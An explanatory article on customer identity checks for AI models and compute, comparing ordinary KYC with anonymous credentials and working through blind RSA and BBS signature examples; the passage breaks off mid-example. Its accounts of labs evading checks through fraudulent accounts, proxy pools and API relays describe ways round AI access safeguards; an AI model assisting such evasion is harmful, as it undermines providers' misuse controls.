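# Anonymous credentials and privacy-preserving customer checks for AI computing power and models

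## Customer checks for AI and the idea of proving a fact without giving a name

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a provider establishes who a customer is and whether it may serve them. Banks have run these checks for decades, and companies that sell access to AI models and cloud companies that rent out the chips to run them now do so too. An anonymous credential could replace part of this check. It is a cryptographically signed statement about a customer, such as "this laboratory has passed a biosafety review", that the customer can show without revealing their identity. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s.

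Customer checks matter more as providers withhold some systems from the general public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that only eligible organisations can use. Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

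### What an ordinary check collects

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business seeking access to certain products may have to supply its legal name, address, tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI can check these against public registers and run a risk screening. An individual presents a physical government ID with a name, date of birth and portrait, and may have to take a selfie to match. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar process. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images for Anthropic, which can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

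Providers may need to know who controls a corporate customer, which a passport does not show. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic complained that firms from countries it does not serve, including China, were gaining access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. It responded with an ownership rule, which RTÉ reported would bar any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions. To apply such a rule, a provider has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain.

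A bank would ask for as much, but the record that builds up afterwards is different. AI companies may keep prompts, whole conversation histories and guesses about the user drawn from them, according to *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). The paper is an account of a meeting at the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies and civil society together on privacy and free expression. An AI tool that a user has connected to email or a browser may also reach private messages, browsing history and passwords. Once the customer has passed an identity check, the provider holds all of this under a verified legal name.

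### Why the join matters

Anyone who has the joined record can look up a person's questions or find out who asked a particular one. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, which used prompts to identify a user. The suspected administrator of several child-abuse sites had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and repeated some of his prompts. The government then obtained a warrant for the account behind two of those prompts, and OpenAI apparently responded with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly narrow, but the worry is that later ones will start from prompts about protest, abortion or immigration status. The digital rights group EFF argues that without privacy protections, people will avoid asking about such things.

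Government requests for this data are increasing. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2024 lists 57 requests for account details and 13 for the content of conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 and 146 for the first half of 2026, roughly eleven times as many eighteen months later. These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and a request isn't evidence of abuse, but the increase supports Pfefferkorn's point that stored data draws requests.

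Governments can also use identity to decide who gets access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributed the total shutdown to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. The Commerce Department later withdrew the controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A provider that had checked every customer's nationality could perhaps have kept serving Americans, but it could also have easily shut out everyone else, even if the proof of nationality had hidden each customer's name. Anonymity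 takes away the power to single out one customer, whether by reading a named critic's questions, threatening to publish them, or cutting off that critic alone, but it does little to prevent exclusion by category.

A provider that knows too little about its customers may miss coordinated abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, ran more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and used the answers to train their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions. To notice that thousands of accounts are acting together, a provider has to compare them, which is harder when it cannot link one use to another. Any anonymous scheme for AI has to address this problem.

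### Issuer, holder and verifier

The usual terms come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Its *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2023) is a draft of a standard that W3C adopted in May 2025. The issuer checks the facts and signs the credential, the holder (the customer) keeps it, and the verifier (the provider) accepts it. In an ordinary check, the AI company does the work of both issuer and verifier. It or a contractor inspects the passport, and then the company decides whether to serve the person.

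Separating the roles does not by itself protect anyone. When a person signs in to a website with an account from another company, that company learns which services the person visits. Dublin Core's *Verifiable Credentials* contrasts this weakness with the newer model, in which the holder obtains the credential once, keeps it, and chooses where to show it.

A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it. The verifier must still judge whether the statement is true or good enough, and under the W3C model each verifier applies its own rules before relying on a claim. A provider's choice of which issuers to trust matters a great deal, because cryptography cannot help a customer if none of those issuers will sign for them. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025), a finding by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, warns that websites will tend to accept the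 few most common issuers. That excludes people, such as refugees, who cannot obtain those credentials or do not feel safe using them.

### What a provider needs to know about one laboratory

Take an invented laboratory of nine people who design vaccines. It wants a restricted biology model, and it wants to rent chips for a few weeks to train a small model on its own data. Depending on the law and on the providers' policies, it may have to establish some or all of the following:

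- It holds a licence. A permit is either in force or it is not, which makes this the simplest claim to sign. Sometimes the provider is the one who needs the permit: Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to the two models.
- Professionals have vetted it. This is a judgement, and it goes stale as staff and projects change. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and controls against misuse by insiders.
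- It is not under sanctions. Here the laboratory has to show that it is absent from a list, and the list changes, so a signature from January proves little in June.
- No company from a restricted country owns it. The claim is about shareholders, and a sale of shares can make it false without anyone at the bench noticing.
- It is within its quota of questions or chip-hours. No issuer can sign this in advance, because it depends on what the laboratory has done since. Someone has to count.

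None of the five claims contains a name. Providers collect names largely to look up the other facts and to have someone to pursue if things go wrong. An anonymous credential proves those facts without a name, but it makes pursuing the customer much harder.

### The laboratory takes the ordinary route

The director fills in the application, sends the registration papers, holds up a passport and takes a selfie. Under OpenAI's biology terms, the laboratory also promises to report any misuse of its access within 24 hours, and OpenAI may suspend that access at its discretion. The cloud company then asks for most of the same papers.

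Six months later, the model provider has a file under the laboratory's legal name. Anyone who reads it can see which virus the team works on, which sequences it tried and which week the experiments failed. The cloud company has another file showing how many chips the laboratory rented and when. A leak or a court order could expose unpublished work from either file.

### The laboratory takes the anonymous route

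The first step is no more private than before, because the laboratory goes to an issuer, such as a national biosafety body, which looks at the same passport and papers. The laboratory's computer picks a long random number as its secret and sends the issuer a commitment to it, which is a value that binds the laboratory to its secret without revealing it. The issuer writes down the facts it has checked, adds the commitment and signs the document. A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a document and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

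To use the model, the laboratory could send the signed document, but that would reveal its name. Selective disclosure, which means showing some of the facts in a credential and hiding the rest, is better because the provider sees "vetted: yes" and a country, but no name or address. However, if the laboratory presents the same signature on every visit, the signature works as a serial number that links the visits. The W3C TAG points out that some selective-disclosure formats always remain traceable with the issuer's help, and that holders of these credentials need a completely new one for each site to prevent the sites from matching their records.

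The laboratory instead sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement might be that the laboratory has an unexpired document signed by the biosafety body, that the document's entry for vetting is yes, that the ultimate parent's country is not on the provider's restricted list, and that the laboratory knows the secret inside the commitment. The provider checks the proof with the issuer's public key and gets a yes or a no. Because the laboratory's software mixes in new random numbers each time, two proofs from this laboratory look no more alike than proofs from two different laboratories. This property, called unlinkability, means that nobody can link two uses of the credential to each other or to its issuance, even if the provider and the issuer pool their files. To get access to chips, the laboratory makes a different proof from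 the same credential, and the cloud company cannot match that proof to the model provider's records.

The issuer still keeps the passport scan and knows who the laboratory is, but it does not see what the laboratory does. The provider sees that activity without learning whose it is. Some existing checks provide part of this separation by contract. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* describes how the firm Yoti checks a user's age, deletes the documents and passes only "pass" or "fail" to Anthropic, which never sees the ID. But users have to trust Yoti to delete the documents, and the result is attached to an account, so the provider can still link the uses of that account.

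Zero-knowledge proofs may make it easier for people to share credentials, according to the W3C TAG. If the laboratory lent its document and its secret to a friend, the provider would see one more valid proof. The TAG also mentions that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer might make proofs forgeable. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs in their identity checks, so a customer who already has a digitally signed ID cannot use it there. Even a proof that works may not satisfy the law. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of identity system, includes proofs that a person is not on a sanctions list, but notes that current financial rules are an obstacle because they require full identities.

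A laboratory's anonymity depends on the size of its anonymity set, the group of customers who could have presented the same proof. Suppose 400 laboratories hold the biosafety credential. A laboratory that proves only that it is vetted could be any of the 400. If the provider also requires proof of country, and twelve of the laboratories are in that country, the set shrinks to twelve. If the provider requires the field of research too, only one laboratory may be left, and even a flawless proof would then reveal which one it is.

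### Who is asking and what is asked

An anonymous credential hides who is asking, but the provider still reads every question. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the second half of 2025 makes the same distinction for legal purposes. "Non-content" data covers a user's name, email address, payment information and transaction history, while "content" covers input and output text and files. If the laboratory used an anonymous credential and did not pay with a card in its own name or connect from its own network address, a demand for its non-content data should yield much less, but a demand for content would yield as much as before.

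This is useful for safety. Anthropic said in its June statement that it keeps customer data from its Fable model for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A provider can still do this without knowing customers' names, but it then can't report anyone.

Content is a weak point for privacy because it can reveal who wrote it. The investigators in the ChatGPT case started with two distinctive prompts and no name, then identified the user through the account. An anonymous credential would have kept the name out of the account, but a laboratory that pastes in its unpublished sequences or a draft listing the authors still identifies itself.

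Hiding the content of a customer's requests requires tools other than anonymous credentials. Abdalla mentions encryption and private processing, in which servers handle a message without revealing its text to the company that runs them. The protection, Abdalla adds, depends on how a company builds it. A provider could use these tools and still know every customer's name. If it combined them with anonymous credentials, it would have very little information for detecting misuse.

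### Kinds of evidence

Claims about anonymous customer checks rest on several kinds of evidence, none of which can replace another. The record of ordinary checks, including those 24,000 fraudulent accounts, shows what providers collect today and who gets past the checks. An anonymous system has to match that baseline, but the record cannot show whether it would.

Mathematical proofs can show that a provider learns nothing from a credential beyond the stated claim, even with the issuer's help, as long as certain computing problems are as hard as cryptographers believe and the software follows the design. The proofs don't cover a careless issuer or a card payment that reveals who the customer is. Published designs for AI models and chips show how the pieces could fit together, and often which problems their designers left unsolved. Speed tests measure how much time and data a scheme requires.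 Systems in public use are better evidence because real people have had to cope with them, but a scheme that works for proving a person's age may not work for a company with four layers of owners.

Re-identification experiments, in which researchers try to match names to records without names, are most informative when they succeed, because a failure shows only that one method did not work on one set of data. Legal texts determine what a provider must have on file. If a rule requires the customer's name and address, the provider cannot lawfully accept an anonymous proof instead. A provider can argue that such a proof is enough when the rule only forbids serving certain people, but it cannot tell from the wording alone whether a regulator would agree.

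## How ordinary identity checks have worked at AI companies

### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. Developers had to show a government ID from a supported country to use its most advanced models through the API, which lets other software call a model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, and that OpenAI was responding to a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its usage policies. An individual can now verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block.

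This limit makes bans harder to evade, because a banned developer can open a new email account in a minute but can't easily get a second passport. To enforce the limit, OpenAI only has to recognize that it has seen a document before. It needs the developer's name only for other purposes, such as matching an applicant to a company register or pursuing someone after an attack.

Developers who fail the check keep their existing access, so it restricts only particular models and features. ChatGPT users face a separate check. OpenAI explains in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks users for a copy of a government ID to confirm that they are eligible, and that it makes no exceptions.

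*Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes software that OpenAI uses to estimate a user's age from the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long their account has existed. If the software estimates that the user is under 18, OpenAI adds protections for teenagers, which an adult can remove by giving Persona a selfie, an ID or both. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it, so an adult who wants the predictions to stop has to provide a selfie or an ID.

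In Italy the age check is compulsory. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the company deactivated the accounts of users who missed the deadline. Those users can recover their accounts through a check at Stripe, a payments company, but this does not change the age status on the account. An adult who wants the teenage protections removed must also go through Persona.

### Anthropic's identity check

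Anthropic introduced ID checks through Persona in April 2026, Biometric Update reported. The checks were slow to reach all users. When the June order on foreign users arrived, Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users' identities, according to Techzine.

Anthropic's revised privacy policy took effect on 8 July. According to ThePrint, the policy lets Anthropic collect an image of the ID, the details printed on it, a photo or video of the person, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software computes from the image. Some jurisdictions treat such templates as biometric data. Anthropic says in its summary of the changes that the policy covers only the Free, Pro and Max plans. Organisations have a separate business check, which Anthropic added to its help page over the summer.

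Accounts differ on which users Anthropic asks for ID. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson described the request as a way for a small subset of users to appeal after the company had flagged but not banned their accounts. Anthropic gives broader grounds on its help page. A user may see the request when trying to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons.

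Users who pass an identity check can still lose their accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic listed reasons it might ban someone after verification, including being under 18 and having created the account from an unsupported location.

### Digital IDs

Some governments now issue digitally signed driving licences and identity cards that are stored in a phone app, or "wallet". Anthropic and OpenAI have kept refusing them for identity checks. Anthropic refused them in June 2026 and still did in late August. In its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, Anthropic tells applicants to have the physical document ready. OpenAI's rules also excluded digital IDs in October.

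The AI companies appear to make this choice, since Persona's *Which documents can I use?* says that the business requesting a check ultimately decides what it requires. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains the refusal, but one plausible reason is that their checks rely on photographing a card. A photograph of a mobile licence captures only the image on the screen, while the licence's security comes from a digital signature that the checking software would have to read directly from the phone.

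Anthropic is more flexible about age. It says users who already have the app made by Yoti, its age-checking contractor, can share a verified "over 18" attribute from the app. Anthropic already accepts this simple form of selective disclosure from ordinary consumers. The company therefore has no general objection to digital proof, at least when a contractor it trusts answers a yes-or-no question.

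### Vetted access for cyber and biology work

It is hard to tell from a request alone whether security work is meant to cause harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone asking a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, a request that could come from a defender who plans to fix them or an attacker who plans to exploit them. OpenAI therefore decided to ask who the user was, and to make the model refuse trusted users less often.

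OpenAI now calls this programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Blue covers defensive tasks such as analysing malware and validating patches, and Red covers advanced security testing that the system's owner has authorised. OpenAI says individuals can apply only for Blue. According to Biometric Update, they show Persona a government ID and go through KYC checks, and OpenAI also considers signals such as device health. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do.

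Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that holds a sign-in secret and never releases it. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to get one. During registration the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI checks against its requirements. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not qualify. To share the key, a member would have to hand over the device itself, whereas a password can be sent by text message. This partly addresses the concern that people will share credentials, and it doesn't depend on knowing the member's name.

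Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers and asks for more evidence at each one:

- **Defense Access** is open to individuals and organisations. They verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations must also attest to basic account security.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and covers up to 75 users. A testing firm needs one proof of standing in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without any of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent sample or reference from its work.
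- **Specialized Access** covers up to 25 users who test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

An outside issuer could examine the same evidence and sign a credential confirming that the holder is a qualified testing firm. This review would be slow. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but is currently missing that target because of high demand. The credential also wouldn't settle how members are monitored after admission. Anthropic retains their data to monitor for misuse, except where an organisation already has an exemption.

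OpenAI's biology programmes are for organisations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic laboratories at US universities and eligible companies with Enterprise or Business agreements can apply to use GPT-Rosalind. The nine-person vaccine laboratory from the earlier example might instead seek fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models. OpenAI asks these applicants about channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, and a named lead responsible for insider threats. In a team of nine, that lead would probably be one of the people who need monitoring. The laboratory also has to tell OpenAI when any information in its application changes, so OpenAI relies partly on the customer to keep the vetting up to date.

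### Who keeps the documents

The age checks come with clear limits on how long anyone may hold a document, while the identity checks do not.

| Check | Who holds the ID or selfie | For how long | What the AI company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, OpenAI | Persona | Up to 7 days after verification | A date of birth or an age prediction |
| Age, Anthropic | Yoti | Until Yoti has checked the age | Pass or fail |
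| Identity, Anthropic | Persona | Anthropic sets the limit but publishes no figure | Access to the records on Persona's platform when needed |
| Organisation, OpenAI | OpenAI does not specify | OpenAI publishes no figure | Business details and the result; OpenAI does not specify who can view the ID |

Part of the reason may be that the passport is no longer needed once an age check is complete. Anthropic wants its identity records available for appeals, so someone has to keep them. Customers have no practical way to confirm either kind of deletion.

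### What the checks caught and missed

The best-documented failure happened before Anthropic's Persona checks began. In its February 2026 account of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These came from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 700 exchanges each, which might not look odd for a busy developer. Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts, so it must have used each one much more heavily. The laboratories used proxy services that resell access from large pools of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

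Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic's list of evidence doesn't include identity documents. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, but when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

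Anthropic doesn't report how many of these accounts had passed any kind of check, so the episode is little help in judging how well passport and selfie checks work. It is better evidence against lighter checks. Anthropic afterwards strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters exploited most.

Customers can avoid an identity check without forging a document by buying access from a reseller. An API relay takes a customer's request, forwards it to a model and returns the answer. The AI company can check the relay's owner, but it may never learn who the relay's customers are. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. The relays let individuals register, and for most of the search the team considered only those that accepted a credit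 card or PayPal and had a minimum deposit of $15 or less. Some relays may have permission to resell access, but the study did not set out to determine this.

Relay customers may not be getting the model they pay for. The team put the same knowledge questions to the relays and the official services and compared their accuracy. Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official service on at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for seven of 35 pairings of relay and model. A difference could also come from altered settings rather than a substitute model. But if some relays do swap in weaker models, the number of relays on sale overstates how many people reach the real model without an identity check.

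Using a relay also carries risks for the customer. These relays can read every request in plain text, and the study could not test whether they keep the conversations. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, than the official service did. The customer's balance at one of them confirmed a charge for the extra tokens. Four relays returned tool calls, which instruct software to take an action, even though the request had disabled them, but none did so in the second round. Someone who uses a relay to stay unknown to OpenAI gives the same questions to another company, which they may know very little about.

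Wu and colleagues also summarise earlier measurements. One study identified 17 "shadow API" services and tested three of them, another measured ten gateways, and an industry brief covered 171 endpoints over 14 days. These numbers give some idea of the supply, but they don't measure how many people buy from relays or how many of those buyers would have failed an official check.

The vetted programmes try to close this gap by contract. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members to resell or pass on their access. Anthropic requires separate approval before a member serves customers, and does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. However, even a legitimate intermediary can make misuse harder to see, because an AI company can verify the intermediary without learning who its users are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon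 research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to military institutions. The researchers had tried to obscure the purpose of their work.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how much misuse these checks have deterred. Case reports cover only people who were caught. They omit people who gave up when asked for a passport, people who passed and went unnoticed, and people who moved to a relay or another company's model. A useful estimate would compare rates of abuse before and after a check began, ideally against a similar model that had no check. The companies' public accounts include neither such a comparison nor the number of people refused. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but argues that, together with its other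 safeguards, they meaningfully reduce the risk. That is a reasonable expectation, but the published cases cannot confirm it.

### Breaches of identity data

Stored identity documents attract thieves, and a customer can't replace a face or a date of birth after a leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. Anthropic also cites reviewing appeals as a reason for looking at the records that Persona holds.

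Persona, the contractor that OpenAI and Anthropic share, has had a security problem too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, reports that about 2,500 files at Persona were exposed. That figure alone does not establish that any customer's identity document leaked. Discord, which had been testing Persona for age checks, decided not to go ahead with it and apologised for not explaining the test to its users.

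With anonymous credentials, thieves could still target the issuer, but there could be fewer passport copies to steal. The vaccine laboratory's director would show a passport once to the issuer, instead of to each model provider and cloud company, each with its own contractor and deletion rules.

### Legitimate customers shut out

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer describes failing an identity check after submitting a Taiwanese national ID in Chinese while their OpenAI account was in English. The system reported an identity mismatch and locked. The developer then changed the account to match the English name on their passport but could not try again.

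Other users passed the document check and still didn't get in. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a user who passed Persona's check but was then told that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not find out why. Anthropic's equivalent programme had approved the same person instantly. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April 2026 says their work email address did not qualify for the new security settings. They opened a personal account, as support had suggested, but OpenAI's system refused it.

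People who pass a check without trouble rarely post about it, so these threads don't show how often checks fail. The posts are consistent with OpenAI's own rules, however. Support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, and OpenAI currently rejects two specific models of hardware key. Its troubleshooting guide also describes a technical fault in Daybreak Blue's verification process. After correcting the fault, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised, and told their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

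Researchers can be excluded before they reach an ID check. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some people doing beneficial work. The programme offers relief to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. A small laboratory without such an agreement could fail to qualify even with impeccable credentials, on paper or on a phone.

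## The cryptography of showing attributes without being traced

Anyone who inspects a paper certificate sees everything printed on it, and two inspectors who compare notes can tell they saw the same one. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to avoid both problems, although the first solution carried very little information. Later solutions carry far more, but they need more complex mathematics and stronger assumptions.

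### Chaum's blind signatures

Chaum (1983), in *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments*, proposed electronic money that a bank could guarantee without learning where each customer spent it. Chaum (1985), in *Security without Identification: Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete*, extended the idea to messages and credentials and explained it using the analogy of an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a slip of paper inside the envelope, and the bank stamps the outside. The carbon copies the stamp onto the slip. When the customer later takes out the slip and spends it, the bank recognises its stamp but cannot tell which envelope the slip came from.

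The digital version can use RSA, a signature scheme from the 1970s. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the power d, divides by N and keeps the remainder (written "mod N"). Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, mod N, which gives back the original number. Someone who knows the two primes that multiply to N can easily work out d.

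Suppose the issuer has N = 55 (5 × 11), e = 3 and d = 27. The vaccine laboratory wants a signature on 7, a serial number it picked at random.

1. The laboratory picks a second random number, the blinding factor 3. It computes 7 × 3³ = 189, which leaves a remainder of 24, and sends 24 to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks the laboratory's papers, raises 24 to the 27th power and returns the remainder, 29.
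3. The laboratory divides out the 3. In arithmetic mod 55 this means multiplying by 37, because 3 × 37 = 111 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 28.
4. The provider receives 7 and 28 and checks that 28³ = 21,952 leaves a remainder of 7.

This works because raising 3³ to the 27th power gives back 3, so the issuer's signature on 24 is 3 times its signature on 7.

The issuer has seen 24 and 29, and the provider has seen 7 and 28. Suppose a second customer spends a token with serial number 2 and signature 18, which is valid because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2. A blinding factor of 23 would also have turned 2 into 24, and dividing 29 by 23 would have given 18, so the issuer's record fits either token. It also fits every other serial number that shares no factor with 55, each with exactly one blinding factor, so a faster computer would not help the issuer identify the token. Chaum (1984),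 in *Blind Signature System*, proved this blindness without assuming that any computation is infeasible, and the blindness holds even if the bank and the shop conspire.

Protection against forgery is weaker. Anyone can factor 55 and find d, so a real issuer needs an N hundreds of digits long. Plain RSA also lets anyone forge a signature by multiplying two others. The two above give 28 × 18 = 504, or 9 mod 55, which is a valid signature on 14 that the issuer never made. Chaum blocked this by accepting only serial numbers whose second half repeats the first. Modern versions scramble the number with a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking value.

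Chaum acknowledged in 1985 that organisations were relying on codes that an attacker could in principle break, while the individual's protection against tracing was "unconditional". Most later schemes in this section have the same imbalance, which matters a great deal for the question of quantum computers.

### Why a one-use token carries so little

The provider has to record serial number 7, or the laboratory could use the same token again. Fifty visits therefore take fifty tokens. That is inconvenient, but the larger problem is that the issuer cannot see what it is signing. It would have signed the hidden number even if the laboratory had encoded "licence class 5" in it, so a provider can't trust anything written there.

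The issuer can convey information only through its choice of key. Chaum's bank would use a different signature for each denomination of money, and his credential scheme uses a different signature for each kind of credential. With five licence classes, thirty countries and a yes or no for vetting, an issuer would need 300 keys. If 400 laboratories were spread across those keys, most keys would cover two or fewer, so the key alone would nearly identify the customer. A laboratory also couldn't show its licence class without revealing its country, because a single key stands for both.

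Privacy Pass, a widely used modern version of Chaum's tokens, has the same limit. The primer *Anonymous credentials* describes Privacy Pass tokens as carrying one bit of information, namely that the user has a credential. A user can tie a token to one website or one day by adding text to it before the issuer signs it blindly, but the issuer never sees the text and so cannot vouch for it.

### Credentials that the holder never hands over

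In 2001 Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published a design in which the holder keeps the signature and gives the verifier a zero-knowledge proof that they have it. The issuer can read the attributes as it signs them, so it can vouch for them. The verifier never sees the signature and so can't use it to trace the holder, who can use one credential any number of times.

Their credentials also use RSA-style arithmetic. In the form that carries several attributes, the issuer publishes n and some fixed numbers a₁, a₂, b and c. A signature on the attributes m₁ and m₂ consists of three numbers v, e and s for which

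vᵉ = a₁^m₁ × a₂^m₂ × bˢ × c (mod n).

Only the issuer, who knows the factors of n, can find the root v. Before each showing, the holder multiplies v by a random power of b and adjusts s to match, so the new v looks fresh but still satisfies the equation. The holder sends the new v and proves knowledge of the remaining numbers without revealing them. Forging a credential would require solving the strong RSA problem, in which the attacker must find a root of a given number but may choose which root.

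BBS signatures do the same job with smaller numbers. They are named after Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, who used a similar construction in 2004. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya described the stand-alone scheme the same year. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version for general use and is a working draft for the Internet Research Task Force, a sister body to the one that sets internet standards.

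BBS works with points on an elliptic curve. A computer can add two points, or multiply a point by a whole number, very quickly. Going backwards, from a point G and its multiple xG to the number x, is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to solve it on well-chosen curves. The issuer's secret key is a number x, and its public key is W = xG₂, where G₂ is a fixed public point. There is also a public starting point P and one further public point for each attribute: H₁ for the licence class, H₂ for the country, and so on. To sign the attributes m₁ to m_L, the issuer computes

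B = P + m₁H₁ + m₂H₂ + … + m_LH_L

A = B ÷ (x + e)

and hands over A and the number e as the signature. Dividing by x + e means finding the point that gives B when multiplied by x + e, which requires knowing x. The draft also adds a term to B for a public header, such as the name of the application. Chairattana-Apirom, Hofheinz and Tessaro (2026), in *Tight Security for BBS Signatures*, write x − e where the draft has x + e, but this only flips the sign of e.

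A verifier doesn't know x and so can't multiply A by x + e to see whether B comes out. It uses a pairing instead, a function h that takes two points and lets a multiplier move from one to the other, so that h(kA, G₂) = h(A, kG₂). The verifier checks that

h(A, W + eG₂) = h(B, G₂).

Since W + eG₂ is (x + e)G₂, the two sides match exactly when (x + e)A = B.

One attribute is usually the holder's own secret, which the issuer sees only as a commitment. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) describes an extension that lets an issuer sign attributes it does not know.

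### Changing the numbers for each showing

A example with small numbers can show the algebra, using remainders mod 101 in place of points. It gives no security, because dividing remainders is easy. Let P = 5, H₁ = 7 for the licence class and H₂ = 11 for the laboratory's secret. The laboratory has a class 3 licence and the secret 20, so B = 5 + 3 × 7 + 20 × 11 = 246, which is 44 mod 101. With x = 9 and e = 4, the issuer needs a number A that gives 44 when multiplied by x + e = 13. The signature is therefore A = 50 and e = 4.

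If the laboratory sent 50 on every visit, 50 would work as its name. Instead it picks two new random numbers, r₁ and r₂, each time and sends three values:

D = r₂B, A′ = r₁r₂A, B′ = r₁D − eA′

| Visit | r₁ and r₂ (secret) | A′ | B′ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 3 | 98 | 74 | 31 |
| Second | 5 and 7 | 33 | 95 | 5 |

In both rows, B′ is A′ multiplied by the issuer's secret key, 9. The verifier can confirm this with a pairing and the public key, but it cannot tell from the values which credential produced them. Another laboratory with a class 3 licence, the secret 50 and the signature A = 34, e = 2 would send exactly the values in the first row if it happened to pick r₁ = 25 and r₂ = 36. As with the blinded RSA token, every laboratory's credential could have produced the record.

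The laboratory still has to show that the attributes are the ones the issuer signed. Say it reveals its licence class and hides its secret. The verifier can compute the visible part, 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The laboratory has to prove that it knows two numbers, 1/r₂ and its secret, for which

26 = (1/r₂) × 31 − secret × 11.

(They are 34 and 20.) It does this with a method due to Claus Schnorr:

1. The laboratory picks two random masks, 10 and 6, and sends 10 × 31 + 6 × 11, which leaves 73.
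2. It receives a random challenge, say 8.
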